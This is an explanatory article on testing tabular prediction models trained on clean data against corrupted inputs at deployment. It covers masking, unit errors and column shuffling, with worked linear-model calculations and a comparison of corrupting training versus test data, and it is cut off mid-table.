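# Testing models trained on clean tables against corrupted inputs at deployment

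## What it means to train on clean data and test on corrupted data

Tabular prediction means estimating an unknown value in a row of a table from the other entries in that row. Banks use it to judge loan applications, and hospitals use it to estimate which patients will need to return to hospital. The models range from logistic regression, which adds up weighted entries, to neural networks and large collections of decision trees. Developers usually test a model on rows held back from the same table as the training rows, so both sets were collected and cleaned in the same way. Rows that arrive later, when the model is in use, may differ because a nurse leaves a field blank, a laboratory changes its units, or a software update reorders the columns.

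To find out how faulty inputs at deployment would affect a model, an investigator can train it on clean data only, deliberately corrupt the inputs of the test rows by increasing amounts, and record how far its score falls.

The example is a hospital table in which each row describes one discharged patient. Five columns hold the features: age, weight in kilograms, systolic blood pressure, creatinine (a blood marker of kidney function) in milligrams per decilitre, and smoking status. A sixth column, the label, records whether the patient returned within thirty days. The model learns from past patients, whose labels the hospital knows, and predicts the label of a patient leaving today.

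### Basic terms

Clean data are data to which nobody has deliberately added errors. They may still contain mistakes, as a real hospital table does before any experiment begins. The clean table is the baseline against which the experiment measures added damage.

A corruption is a rule that changes feature values but not the label. If x is a patient's correct row and c is the corruption, the model receives c(x), but the correct label is still y. For example, mistyping a patient's weight does not affect whether she comes back. Masking cells, adding noise and shuffling a column's values among patients are all corruptions. Severity is the amount of corruption. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) defines a corruption setting as a corruption type paired with a severity level.

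Severity can mean the share of cells corrupted or the size of the errors, which makes levels hard to compare across studies. *FlagGAM* (Zhao and Welsch, 2026) adds noise to up to half of the numerical test cells, with a standard deviation half that of the column. In its "High" setting, *Picket* (Liu, Zhou and Rekatsinas, 2020) also corrupts half the cells of each noisy row, but with a standard deviation five times the column's, so the typical error is ten times as large.

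A missing feature is a value or a whole column that was available in training but is absent at prediction. Sometimes the absence is predictable. Zhao and Welsch, for example, removed the length of the sales call from a bank marketing table because it isn't known before the call is made. *AdapTable* (2024) tests two other cases. In the first, each cell of the test table has a one-in-five chance of being missing, which resembles careless data entry. In the second, a single random draw per column determines whether it is missing from every test row, which resembles a broken feed. The cell-by-cell test fills each missing entry, such as a patient's weight, with a random value from the same column of the training data instead of leaving it blank.

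It also matters why a value is missing. *QuAIL* (Sabella, Archetti and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual three kinds of missing values. Values are missing completely at random if their absence has nothing to do with the patient, as when a scanner drops one form in twenty. They are missing at random, despite the name, if their absence depends on something recorded, such as age. They are missing not at random if their absence depends on the missing value itself, as when staff cannot weigh the heaviest patients. Masking randomly chosen cells produces only the first kind, but Sabella and colleagues regard the other two as closer to real failures and much harder to detect.

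An inconsistent feature is present but differs in unit, coding, spelling or meaning between training and use. If the laboratory switches creatinine to micromoles per litre, every value becomes about 88 times larger, and a healthy patient's kidneys appear to have failed. Liu and colleagues imitate such faults by multiplying or dividing numbers by ten and adding typing errors to text. They also consider missing values that ordinary checks don't catch, such as those entered as 99999. *Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) corrupts data only at test time, multiplying chosen columns by a drift factor and moving categories into an "unknown" group.

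Imputation replaces a missing value with an estimate. Zhao and Welsch use the training set's median for numbers and its most frequent value for categories, unless a model handles missing values itself. With imputation, a score on data with missing values depends on both the model and the imputation rule, so a better rule could improve the score without any change to the model.

Distribution shift is the broadest of these terms and covers any difference between the data a model learned from and the data it receives in use. Corruption is one cause, but the distribution can also shift when every record is correct. For example, if the hospital opens a ward for the elderly, the ages in the table rise.

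### Who can still act on the error

People have time to respond to errors in training data. Hospital staff can look up the paper file, delete a doubtful row or convert a unit, and developers can choose a training method that relies less on a column that has often been wrong. Sabella and colleagues take the last approach, corrupting only the training cells and keeping the validation and test data clean. Their experiment measures how well a model learns from faulty records, not how a finished model responds to them.

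Deployment-time corruption, also called inference-time or test-time corruption, occurs after training has ended. The model returns a prediction for whatever row it receives, and a clinician reading that prediction may not know that a creatinine value in the row is in the wrong unit. Picket, a system from Liu and colleagues, filters out suspicious rows before training. In deployment it can only flag a row for a person to review, which does not recover the lost value.

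Liu and colleagues also define harm at this stage in terms of a "victim sample", a row that the model would have classified correctly in its clean form but misclassifies in its corrupted form. A row that lists a patient's weight as 82 kilograms instead of 80 is probably not a victim sample. A row with no errors that the model misclassifies is not one either.

Security research distinguishes poisoning from evasion, but the terms do not correspond exactly to corruption at training and at test time. *Certified Robust Neural Networks* (Bennouna, Lucas and Van Parys, 2023) defines poisoning as a drastic change to a fraction of the training points, and evasion as a small perturbation of the instances, typically at test time. The paper adds that evasion-type noise also occurs in training data and needs no attacker. Random corruption does not depend on the model, so it tests average performance,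 whereas an adversary chooses the input most likely to make that particular model fail.

### The protocol

Zhao and Welsch call the procedure "clean-train, corrupted-test". With small variations it runs as follows.

1. Split the clean table at random into training rows and test rows, e.g., 80% and 20%.
2. Fit the model on the training rows. Make every choice of settings there too, using a validation portion taken from the training rows.
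3. Freeze the model, together with its preprocessing: the medians for imputation, the scaling of each column and the list of known categories.
4. Score the frozen model on the clean test rows.
5. Copy the test rows and corrupt the features in the copies at several severities. Leave the labels alone, and give every competing model the same corrupted copies.
6. Score the frozen model on each copy.
7. Repeat with new random seeds.
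8. Plot the average score against severity, with its spread. This plot is the degradation curve.

The third step is easy to get wrong. If the software recalculates a column's average and spread from the corrupted test rows, it may cancel out a unit error that affects the whole column, and the experiment then tests a pipeline that adapts to the fault.

Studies also differ in what they repeat in step seven. Zhao and Welsch use 1,000 seeds, each with a new split of the table, so the spread in their results reflects both which rows landed in the test set and chance in training. *From Snow to Rain* (Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues, 2026) applies the same kind of test to photographs of traffic signs. It trains each model five times and scores it on the benchmark's test images, so the spread in its results reflects only the training runs.

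### Measuring the loss

Let A(0) be the score on clean test rows and A(s) the score at severity s, on a measure where higher is better. The absolute drop is

D(s) = A(0) − A(s)

and the relative drop is

R(s) = (A(0) − A(s)) / A(0).

Zhao and Welsch calculate the absolute drop for each split and then average the drops. Their score is the AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The table below gives their results on a heart disease dataset with randomly masked test cells. The AUROC under corruption is the clean score minus the average drop, and the relative drop is the average drop divided by the clean score.

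| Model | Clean | 25% of cells missing | 50% of cells missing | Absolute drop at 50% | Relative drop at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.865 | 0.824 | 0.763 | 0.102 | 11.8% |
| Random forest (average of 500 trees) | 0.891 | 0.830 | 0.770 | 0.121 | 13.6% |
| Explainable boosting machine (one learned curve per feature) | 0.895 | 0.867 | 0.837 | 0.058 | 6.5% |
| XGBoost (trees built in sequence) | 0.908 | 0.880 | 0.853 | 0.055 | 6.1% |
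| FlagGAM (sum of simple threshold rules) | 0.880 | 0.858 | 0.835 | 0.045 | 5.1% |

FlagGAM, the model Zhao and Welsch propose, loses the least by either measure. XGBoost still ranks patients better at every severity because it scored higher on clean data. The random forest loses more than logistic regression but still finishes slightly ahead. Zhao and Welsch note that the model with the smallest drop need not have the highest score under corruption. A hospital choosing a model would want to see the whole curve, and the score at the severity it expects arguably matters more than the drop.

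The differences between the leading models are also small compared with the variation between splits. The drops of FlagGAM and XGBoost differ by 0.010, while their standard deviations across splits are 0.018 and 0.023. Logistic regression loses more performance when corruption rises from 25% to 50% of the cells than when it rises from zero to 25%, and the random forest loses almost the same amount each time. However, two levels of corruption give only limited evidence about the shape of these curves.

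The relative drop can understate the loss for a score like AUROC, where random ranking scores 0.5 rather than zero. If logistic regression fell from 0.865 to 0.5, it would have lost all ability to rank patients, but its relative drop would be only 42%. Dividing the drop by A(0) − 0.5 instead of A(0) avoids this problem.

### ImageNet-C and unforeseen corruption

The modern form of the test comes from image recognition. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, created ImageNet-C by corrupting the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They applied 15 types of corruption in four groups: noise, blur, weather and digital faults such as heavy compression. Each type has five severities, which makes 75 corruptions. Wiemann, Melchior and Saydjari (2026), in *Interleaved Noise Injection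 Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance*, still use ImageNet-C.

Hendrycks and Dietterich report two summary figures, both as a percentage of the result for AlexNet, an early neural network. The first compares error on corrupted images, and the second compares how much error rises from clean to corrupted images. They call the second figure "relative", meaning relative to AlexNet's rise, not to the model's own clean score. ResNet-50, a later network, misclassified 23.9% of clean images, against 43.5% for AlexNet. Its error on corrupted images was 76.7% of AlexNet's, but its rise in error was 105.0% of AlexNet's, which is slightly worse. Most of the apparent gain in robustness came from better recognition of clean images.

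"Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations" asks researchers not to train on the ImageNet-C corruptions, and to say so if they do, because training on them leads to an overestimate of robustness. It provides four separate corruptions for tuning, one for each group.

A corruption is unforeseen if nobody used that kind of corruption to train the model, tune it or choose it over another. This condition matters because, as Bennouna and colleagues observe, people typically do not know which type of corruption affects their data. Training on the tested corruption clearly breaks the condition. In the traffic sign experiments of Martínez-Martínez and colleagues, the model trained only on clean images was right 57.9% of the time under the heaviest rain, while the best of the models trained with artificially generated weather reached 70.2%. The improvement against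 rain is real, but it is not evidence of how the model would handle a fault that its developers did not think of.

Tuning on the corrupted test set breaks the condition less visibly. Suppose the hospital trains twenty versions of its model on clean records and keeps the one that scores best on test rows with masked cells. No masked row entered the training data, but the hospital still chose the model for how it handles masked cells. Part of that model's lead may be luck with those particular rows, in which case its score overstates how well it would do on new patients with gaps in their records. A unit error would still be unforeseen, because it played no part in the choice.

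The boundary between these cases is less firm. Hendrycks and Dietterich permit training with other distortions, such as uniform noise. Wiemann and colleagues train with Gaussian or impulse noise, and ImageNet-C contains both, so an average over its 15 types mixes foreseen corruptions with unforeseen ones such as fog. A kind of corruption used in training is also still foreseen if only its severity changes in the test. Liu and colleagues train the flagging part of Picket on random noise at levels that differ from those in the test, so random noise is foreseen but systematic errors are not. Designers can also anticipate a corruption without training on it. FlagGAM treats a missing value as no evidence in either direction, so its designers had gaps in mind although they trained it without adding any.

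*Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) quotes the criticism that benchmarks like ImageNet-C underestimate robustness in many applications, because they assume no prior knowledge of a corruption even when the model meets the same one repeatedly. For example, if a laboratory changes its units, the same error appears in every record it sends, and hospital staff could have noticed and corrected it by the second week. The criticism applies less to scattered typing errors, because earlier mistakes help little in correcting new ones.

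## Shuffling feature columns in the test set, worked through on a small model

Shuffling keeps every value but puts it in the wrong place, whereas masking removes values and noise alters them. This can happen when hospital software attaches one patient's blood results to another patient's record. Researchers use "column shuffling" for two different operations, and a model that performs well under one can fail completely under the other.

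### Within-column shuffling and column reordering

Within-column shuffling permutes one column's values across the rows, so a patient gets another patient's value. Column reordering keeps each patient's values together but changes the column order. The table below shows both for four patients. Each entry lists age, weight and creatinine, except in the last column, where creatinine comes first.

| Patient | Returned | Clean row | Creatinine shuffled | Columns reordered |
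|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | no | 34, 62, 0.8 | 34, 62, 2.4 | 0.8, 34, 62 |
| B | no | 51, 95, 1.0 | 51, 95, 0.8 | 1.0, 51, 95 |
| C | yes | 68, 74, 1.9 | 68, 74, 1.0 | 1.9, 68, 74 |
| D | yes | 83, 58, 2.4 | 83, 58, 1.9 | 2.4, 83, 58 |

Shuffling leaves the average creatinine (1.525) and its range unchanged, so a check on column averages would not detect it. But it breaks the connection between a patient's creatinine and the rest of that patient's data, including the label. Patient A, the youngest, now has the highest creatinine in the table. Reversing the shuffle requires the laboratory's records, whereas reordering the columns loses no information and can be undone by anyone who knows their names.

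Suppose a model scores patients as 0.05 × age + 0.01 × weight + 1 × creatinine and flags those who score above 5. On the clean rows the scores are 3.12, 4.50, 6.04 and 7.13, so it correctly flags C and D. With creatinine shuffled, the scores are 4.72, 4.30, 5.14 and 6.63. The model still flags C and D, because they are also the oldest. With the columns reordered, the model multiplies body weight by creatinine's coefficient. The scores then range from 58.95 to 95.56, so it flags everyone and ranks the patients by body weight.

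A neural network with one input slot per feature fails in the same way. Each unit in its first layer computes a weighted sum of the slots, and each weight applies to a fixed slot, regardless of which feature is in it. *SubTab* (Uçar, Hajiramezanali and Edwards, 2021) keeps the order of features fixed during training so that the same features always reach the same input units. Scaling can make the failure worse. If creatinine averaged 1.0 in training with a standard deviation of 0.5, a body weight of 62 kilograms in that slot is scaled to 122 standard deviations above the mean.

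This failure happens only when the column order changes between training and use. *TACTICL* (2026), a study of how to compress models pretrained on many tables, draws one random column order and applies it to both the training and test rows. This can show that a model favours some orders over others, but it does not simulate a data feed that changes after training. Order alone can still affect the accuracy of pretrained models. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) found differences of about eight percentage points on the worst datasets.

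The name doesn't reliably show which operation a paper means. *TRL-Bench* (2026) uses "column shuffle" for a change in the order of columns. In *When Large Language Models Know the Table*, Silvestri, Veglianti and colleagues (2025) use the name "like" for something close to within-column shuffling. They draw each column's values independently, which preserves the distribution of every column but destroys the relationships within rows. They use it to test whether a language model has already seen a public dataset, not whether it can withstand faulty inputs.

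### The cost to a correct linear model

A linear model allows an exact calculation of the damage from within-column shuffling. Let the label be a number, such as the cost of a patient's care, that follows the rule

y = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + ε

where each w is a weight, each x is a feature and ε is random noise with mean zero and variance σ². The features are independent of each other and of the noise, and feature j has variance σ_j². Suppose the model has learned b and the weights exactly. Its only error on clean rows is then the noise, and its mean squared error is σ².

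Now shuffle the columns in a set S. In each of those columns the row receives x_j′, a value from another row, but its label still reflects the original x_j. The prediction error becomes

ε + Σ w_j (x_j − x_j′), summed over the columns in S.

Because x_j and x_j′ are independent draws from the same column, their difference has mean zero and variance 2σ_j². The terms are uncorrelated, so their variances add up:

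mean squared error = σ² + 2 Σ w_j²σ_j².

Replacing the same columns with their means would increase the mean squared error by half as much as shuffling them. The difference between x_j and its column's mean has variance σ_j², so the increase is Σ w_j²σ_j². Both methods remove the patient's own values, but shuffling also adds variation from another patient's.

In a finite table, a random permutation sometimes returns a value to its own row, so the two draws are not quite independent. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, give the exact result for a linear model fitted by least squares and evaluated on its training rows. Averaged over all permutations, shuffling column j raises the total squared error by 2w_j² times the sum of squared deviations from the column's mean. That sum is 1.7075 for the four creatinine values above. With a weight of 1, the squared changes in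 score add up to 3.415 on average over the 24 permutations, and to 3.66 for the permutation in the table.

The factor of two also holds beyond linear models. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) prove that when a model predicts perfectly and its features are independent, shuffling a column raises the squared error by twice that feature's "total index", the average variance left in the output once all other features are fixed.

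### A model with three features

The model has three independent features with variance 1 and weights of 3, 2 and 1, and the noise also has variance 1. Shuffling the features adds 18, 8 and 2 respectively to the mean squared error. The table shows the expected error as more columns are shuffled. When the columns are chosen at random, the error shown is the average over every possible set of that size.

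| Columns affected | Shuffled, random choice | Shuffled, largest weight first | Shuffled, smallest weight first | Replaced by mean, random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10.33 | 19 | 3 | 5.67 |
| 2 | 19.67 | 27 | 11 | 10.33 |
| 3 | 29 | 29 | 29 | 15 |

Always predicting the average label would give an expected error of 15, the variance of y (9 + 4 + 1 + 1). The model's expected error is higher than that when two random columns are shuffled, or when only the column with the largest weight is. The model cannot detect that its inputs are wrong, so it still makes predictions far from the average, based on values that belong to other rows.

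The errors for randomly chosen columns lie on a straight line because each column adds the same amount regardless of which others are already shuffled. This holds for a linear model with independent features and squared error, but there is no reason to expect a straight line from a deep network.

### Choosing what to shuffle

The table also shows how much the result depends on which columns are shuffled. Shuffling randomly chosen columns estimates the damage from a fault that is equally likely to hit any column, while shuffling the most important columns first comes closer to the worst case. The second approach makes it harder to compare models, because two models may rely on different columns. If each model's own most important columns are shuffled, the models are no longer tested on the same corrupted rows. Using one model's ranking for both puts that model at a disadvantage.

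The sets of shuffled columns can be nested or fresh. For nested sets, the investigator draws one random order of the columns and shuffles the first, then the first two, and so on, keeping the earlier shuffles in place. For fresh sets, she draws a new set at each severity. In the example, fresh sets could produce an error of 19 with one column shuffled (the one with weight 3) and 11 with two (those with weights 2 and 1), so more corruption would appear to help. Nesting prevents such reversals in the expected error here, but an unlucky early choice affects the rest of that curve. With either method, the investigator needs to average over many draws, since a table with 20 columns has 15,504 different sets of five.

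It makes sense to use most of the repeats on different sets of columns. On a test set of 1,000 rows, repeatedly shuffling the column with weight 3 would give errors around 19, with a standard deviation of about 0.6. Changing which single column is shuffled gives a much larger standard deviation of 6.6.

Severity can also mean the share of rows affected. Shuffling a random third of the cells in every column gives an expected error of 10.33, the same as shuffling one random column completely. The average error therefore does not show whether a single feed broke or mistakes are scattered across the table. The cell-by-cell test in *AdapTable*, which fills gaps with draws from the training column, resembles scattered shuffling.

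Uçar and colleagues describe three ways of choosing which cells to corrupt when they add noise during training, and a tester could use the same three. They select a block of neighbouring columns, a random set of columns, or a different random set of columns for each row. One of their noise types, "swap noise", replaces the value in a chosen cell with another value from the same column. Corrupting a block of neighbouring columns is a reasonable way to imitate a faulty feed if the table keeps columns from the same source together.

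Uçar and colleagues convert the 14 features of a census table into 101 columns, mostly by giving each category its own column of zeros and ones. Shuffling those columns separately could leave a person's row with two occupations or none. Shuffling the original occupation column before the conversion avoids this.

### One shared permutation or several

An investigator shuffling several columns can use one permutation for all of them or a separate permutation for each. With a shared permutation, patient A receives all of patient D's laboratory results, whereas separate permutations could give A creatinine from D and blood pressure from B. Faulty joins between tables tend to resemble a shared permutation because they attach a whole block of columns to the wrong person.

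With independent features, both methods have the same expected cost. With correlated features they differ. Let C be the sum of w_j w_k Cov(x_j, x_k) over all pairs of different columns in S, counting each pair in both orders. For a correct linear model, the increase in mean squared error is

2 Σ w_j²σ_j² + 2C with one shared permutation,

2 Σ w_j²σ_j² + C with separate permutations.

The covariance enters twice under a shared permutation because the patient's true values are correlated with each other, and so are the values that replace them. Under separate permutations, the replacement values come from different people and are uncorrelated.

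For two features with variance 1, weights 3 and 2 and a correlation of 0.5, mean squared error increases by 38 when both columns are shuffled with the same permutation and by 32 when each is shuffled separately. If the second weight is −2 instead, the increases are 14 and 20, because the contributions of the shuffled-in values partly cancel when both values come from the same person. Neither design always raises the error more, so a study needs to state which it used.

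Correlation between the shuffled columns and the untouched ones makes no difference to a correct linear model. It does matter if the model's weights are wrong. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, give the cost of moving a block of columns together for any linear model, correct or not. If X₁ is the block, X₂ the remaining features and β₁ and β₂ the model's weights for them, the increase in mean squared error is

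2 {Cov(Y, X₁)β₁ − β₂′Cov(X₂, X₁)β₁}.

This quantity can be negative. Fisher and colleagues give the example of a model that treats a feature as positively related to the outcome when the relationship is negative. Shuffling that feature improves the model's predictions, so a small drop in performance may mean that the model is badly fitted rather than robust.

### Duplicate features

Tables often hold the same information twice. Suppose a hospital records a patient's weight on admission and again on the ward, and the two columns are identical. Let the true coefficient on this feature be 3, and let the feature and the noise each have variance 1. One model gives the first column a coefficient of 3 and the second a coefficient of 0, while another gives each column 1.5. Both models make the same predictions on clean rows.

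| Columns shuffled | All weight on one copy | Weight split equally |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 1 |
| One copy, chosen at random | 10 | 5.5 |
| Both, with separate permutations | 19 | 14.5 |
| Both, with one shared permutation | 19 | 19 |

If one of the two copies is chosen at random and shuffled, splitting the weight between them halves the expected damage from 9 to 4.5. The damage to the first model is 18 if the shuffled copy is the one it uses and 0 otherwise, while the damage to the second is 2 × 1.5² = 4.5 either way. Splitting helps because damage grows with the square of the weight. It gives no protection against a fault that hits both copies together, and two columns that come from the same scale may well fail together.

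Duplicate features also make the degradation curve steeper as more columns are shuffled. In the second model, shuffling the first column raises the error by 4.5, and shuffling the next with a separate permutation raises it by a further 9, because the model still had one intact copy after the first shuffle. Interactions between features have the opposite effect. If the label is the product of two independent features with mean zero and variance 1, plus noise, shuffling one of them raises the error by 2 and shuffling the other as well adds nothing. A network that combines redundant features with interactions can produce either shape, or different shapes over different parts of the curve.

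### The accuracy floor

Many tabular models predict a class rather than a number, and their accuracy does not fall to zero when the inputs become useless. If a share p of patients belongs to the larger class and the model predicts that class for a share q of patients, without regard to who they are, its expected accuracy is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

Suppose 90% of patients do not return, and the model predicts "no return" for 90% of all patients. Even if shuffling makes the predictions independent of the labels, the model will be right 82% of the time. A clean accuracy of 95% would then fall by only 13 percentage points. Predicting "no return" for everybody would give an accuracy of 90%.

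*GOTabPFN* (2026), which develops a pretrained model for tables with very many columns, reports a real example. The test table has 40 samples in one class and 22 in the other, and the model's clean accuracy is 98.39%. Setting every input to zero or an average lowers accuracy to 64.52%, the same as always choosing the larger class. Randomly permuting the feature rows, which applies the same permutation to every column, lowers accuracy to 54.84%. Chance agreement would be about 54%, given how often the model predicts each class. As in the linear example, wrong values reduce accuracy more than uninformative ones.

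That last score was predictable from the clean results, because after a shared permutation of every column the model makes the same predictions but for the wrong patients. The right-hand end of such a curve is therefore a poor measure of how the model handles a partial fault, which is better measured at intermediate severities.

Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy within each class, so it removes the effect of unequal class sizes. With two classes, a model that always predicts the same class scores 50%. In AdapTable's results on a table of childhood lead data, logistic regression, a random forest and two other tree-based models all have a balanced accuracy of 50.0% and a macro F1, which also averages over the classes, of 47.9%. These figures would be consistent with models that put every child in the larger class, if that class holds about 92% of the children. Their ordinary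 accuracy would then be about 92%, even though they cannot distinguish between the two classes.

### Permutation importance

Shuffling test columns has been used longer to explain models than to test their robustness. Leo Breiman introduced the method in 2001 together with random forests. To measure a column's importance, an analyst shuffles its values, runs the existing model again and records how much the error rises. Breiman did this for each tree using rows left out of that tree's training.

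In the three-feature example, the permutation importances are 18, 8 and 2. Their average is 9.33, and adding the clean error of 1 gives 10.33, the expected error with one random column shuffled. The first step of the degradation curve is therefore the average importance. At later steps, the increase in error is not always the sum of the shuffled columns' importances. In the duplicate model above, each copy has an importance of 4.5, but shuffling both with the same permutation raises the error by 18.

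Fisher and colleagues define a closely related measure, "model reliance", as the error after shuffling divided by the error before. A value of 1 means the model does not rely on the feature, and a value of 2 means shuffling doubles the error. The three features in the example have values of 19, 9 and 3. If the noise variance were 10 instead of 1, the first feature's value would drop to 2.8, although shuffling it would still add 18 to the error. The ratio can therefore make a model with high error on clean data look robust.

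Fisher and colleagues average over every pairing of one row's value with another row's remaining features and label, so the result doesn't depend on a single random shuffle. With 1,000 rows there are 999,000 such pairings, but for linear models they derive a formula whose computing time grows only in proportion to the number of rows. They suggest that such measures can help identify which inputs need precise measurement and when a model may fail, which a corruption test also aims to do.

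Their main argument is that many models can fit the same data almost equally well while relying on different features. The range of reliance across such models, which they call "model class reliance", can be wide. In the example with two identical columns, weights of 6 and −3 give the same clean predictions as 3 and 0, but shuffling one copy, chosen at random, adds 45 to the expected error instead of 9. A curve from one trained network describes only that network, and an investigator would have to train the architecture several times to say anything about it.

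### Impossible rows

Hooker and Mentch argue that permutation importance can be highly misleading when features depend on each other. Shuffling a column that records pregnancy, for example, produces pregnant men. Borgonovo and colleagues mention retired children and people who graduated from high school before they were born. Such rows don't appear in the training data, so the model's predictions for them depend on how it extrapolates. A later version of Hooker and Mentch's paper, with Zhou as a third author, is titled "Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation".

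The simulations use ten features with known weights, two of which are strongly correlated. Random forests and neural networks rank the correlated pair above three other features with the same weight, and often above a feature whose weight is 20% larger. When the features are independent, the ranking is correct. Linear models rank the features correctly in both cases, so the error requires both correlated features and a flexible model.

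A smaller experiment by Hooker and Mentch helps to explain why. They generate data in which only one of two correlated features affects the outcome, and train a random forest on 200 rows. Near the training data, the forest mostly ignores the irrelevant feature. Where one feature is high and the other low, there are hardly any training rows, and the forest's predictions begin to depend on both features. Shuffling moves many rows into those regions, so the irrelevant feature appears to matter. Neural networks have a different weakness in those regions, where networks trained on different samples of the data disagree more.

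This seems right as a criticism of explanations. An analyst who wants to know which features a model uses for ordinary patients should not base the answer on patients who cannot exist.

A corruption test instead measures how a model handles corrupted records. If a faulty join can give a man's record a positive pregnancy status, the hospital needs to know what the model will do with that record. Errors from poor extrapolation are then part of the damage, not a flaw in the measurement. Similarly, a random forest that reacts to an irrelevant feature on corrupted rows has a real weakness in deployment, even though ranking its features by that reaction would be misleading.

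This reply covers only faults that resemble random shuffling. A simple rule could reject impossible records, such as one for a pregnant man, before they reach the model, and the test would then exaggerate the harm. A join that slips by one row may also do less damage than a random shuffle. For example, if the table is sorted by age, each patient receives the values of someone almost the same age. To test for this fault, an investigator can shift the column by one row instead of shuffling it.

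Restricted permutations are a milder test that keeps the corrupted rows plausible. In one of the methods proposed by Borgonovo and colleagues, the analyst transforms each feature to follow a normal distribution and predicts it from the other features. She then shuffles only the part that the other features do not explain, adds it back to the prediction and converts the result to the original scale. A patient's weight might then change to that of someone else with a similar height and age. The new rows follow the same distribution as the originals if a Gaussian copula describes the dependence between features.

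For a correct linear model with two normally distributed features whose correlation is 0.95, a restricted shuffle does about a tenth as much measured damage as an ordinary one. The restricted shuffle represents believable errors that routine checks would probably miss, while the ordinary shuffle represents errors that no check has filtered out.

Hooker and Mentch also recommend removing a feature and training a new model without it. If two columns are identical, removing one doesn't hurt performance, because the new model can use the other. This test measures how much performance a hospital would lose if it knew a column was broken and had time to retrain. Until it retrains, the hospital has only the frozen model, which still applies the original weight to the broken column.

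### Severity sweeps with deep models

The figures for the linear model are calculations, not evidence of how a deep network would perform. Published tests of deep models partly resemble a column-shuffling sweep. *P-Transformer* (2023), whose model combines medical tables with free-text notes, corrupts randomly chosen table features at rates of 5%, 10%, 15% and 20%. The model outperforms the alternatives on all three prediction tasks at each rate, and its results generally worsen more slowly. The paper suggests that the notes, which remained uncorrupted, may explain this. The comparison therefore measures the value of a second source of information as well as the robustness of the network that reads the table.

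GOTabPFN includes a column shuffle at only one severity, at which accuracy collapses. The same model keeps an accuracy of 95.16% under strong added noise, so a model that resists noise can still fail when values come from other rows. *Multi-Agent Debate* uses several severities, but its corruptions do not include column shuffling. Experiments with TabTransformer, a neural network for tables, replace single cells rather than shuffling whole columns. *Table2Image* (2024) observes that few studies compare types of corruption, levels of severity and clean performance under one protocol.

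A sweep for a deep model could follow the usual protocol of training on clean data and testing on corrupted data. The investigator would train each network several times, then shuffle 0%, 10%, 25%, 50% and 100% of the test columns. The columns would be chosen using at least 20 random column orders, with each larger set containing the smaller ones from the same order. Running the sweep once with the same row permutation for every shuffled column, and once with a separate permutation for each, would show how much the networks depend on relationships between those columns.

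Two reference lines would make the curves easier to interpret. The first is the score after replacing the same columns with their training means or most frequent categories. If the shuffled curve falls below this line, the hospital would do better to replace a suspect column this way than to leave it in. The second is the score from ignoring all the features. If the curve falls below that line, the hospital would do better to switch the model off until someone repairs the data.

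## Corrupting the training set, the test set or both

A shuffling test corrupts only the rows given to a trained model. Training records can be faulty too, often in the same way, because the same laboratory or ward supplies both sets of records. An investigator can therefore corrupt the training set, the test set, both or neither, and the damage from the same fault varies with which sets are corrupted.

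### One noisy feature

Suppose the label y equals a feature x, which has mean zero and variance 1. Corruption adds independent noise u, also with mean zero and variance 1, so the model receives x + u. The model multiplies its input by a single weight b, fitted by least squares on a large training set.

With clean training data, b is 1. With corrupted training data it is

b = Cov(x + u, y) / Var(x + u) = 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5,

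because half of the variation in the input is noise and has nothing to do with the label. Statisticians call this an errors-in-variables problem.

| Training data | Test data | Label minus prediction | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | x − x = 0 | 0 |
| Clean | Corrupted | x − (x + u) = −u | 1 |
| Corrupted | Clean | x − 0.5x = 0.5x | 0.25 |
| Corrupted | Corrupted | x − 0.5(x + u) = 0.5x − 0.5u | 0.5 |

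On corrupted rows, the clean-trained model has an error of 1, the same as always predicting the average label. The model trained on matching noise gives the noisy feature a lower weight, which lets through only a quarter of the noise variance but also makes the model underestimate the effect of x.

For noise with variance v, the errors are v when only the test set is corrupted, (v / (1 + v))² when only the training set is, and v / (1 + v) when both are.

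| Noise variance | Test set only | Training set only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.64 | 0.8 |

Corrupting only the test set increases error the most at every noise level, and that increase has no upper limit. When the training set has matching noise, the error never exceeds 1.

Cleaning the training data can therefore make a model's predictions worse. If a hospital's old and new records both have noise of variance 1, a model trained on the old records has an error of 0.5 on the new ones. Cleaning only the old records and retraining doubles the error to 1, while cleaning only the new ones halves it to 0.25. *The effects of mismatched train and test data cleaning pipelines* (2025), based on more than 6,000 fitted models, reports that such mismatches can meaningfully change the performance of regression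 models. They sometimes improve the test score, and they can change which model a developer would choose.

Classification can behave differently. Suppose the label records only whether x is above zero, and x and the noise u are normally distributed. By symmetry, a model trained on noisy data still puts its threshold at zero, so noise in the training set alone does not reduce accuracy. Noise in the test set pushes a quarter of the rows across the threshold, whether or not the training set was noisy. Training with matching noise helps a classifier only if it moves the threshold or shifts weight to better features.

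### Nine datasets and three scenarios

In *The Effects of Data Quality on Machine Learning Performance*, Budach, Feuerpfeil and colleagues (2022) used real tables to compare the effects of corrupting the training set, the test set or both. They used nine datasets and fifteen algorithms, divided equally between classification, regression and clustering. Clustering has no separate training and test sets, so the comparison is possible only for classification and regression.

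| Dataset | Prediction | Rows | Categorical features | Numerical features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | whether a borrower kept to the contract | 1,000 | 13 | 7 |
| Contraceptive | choice of method, in three classes | 1,473 | 7 | 2 |
| Telco | whether a customer cancelled | 7,032 | 16 | 3 |
| Houses | sale price | 1,460 | 46 | 33 |
| IMDB | rating of a film or series | 5,993 | 8 | 4 |
| Cars | price of a used Volkswagen | 15,157 | 3 | 5 |

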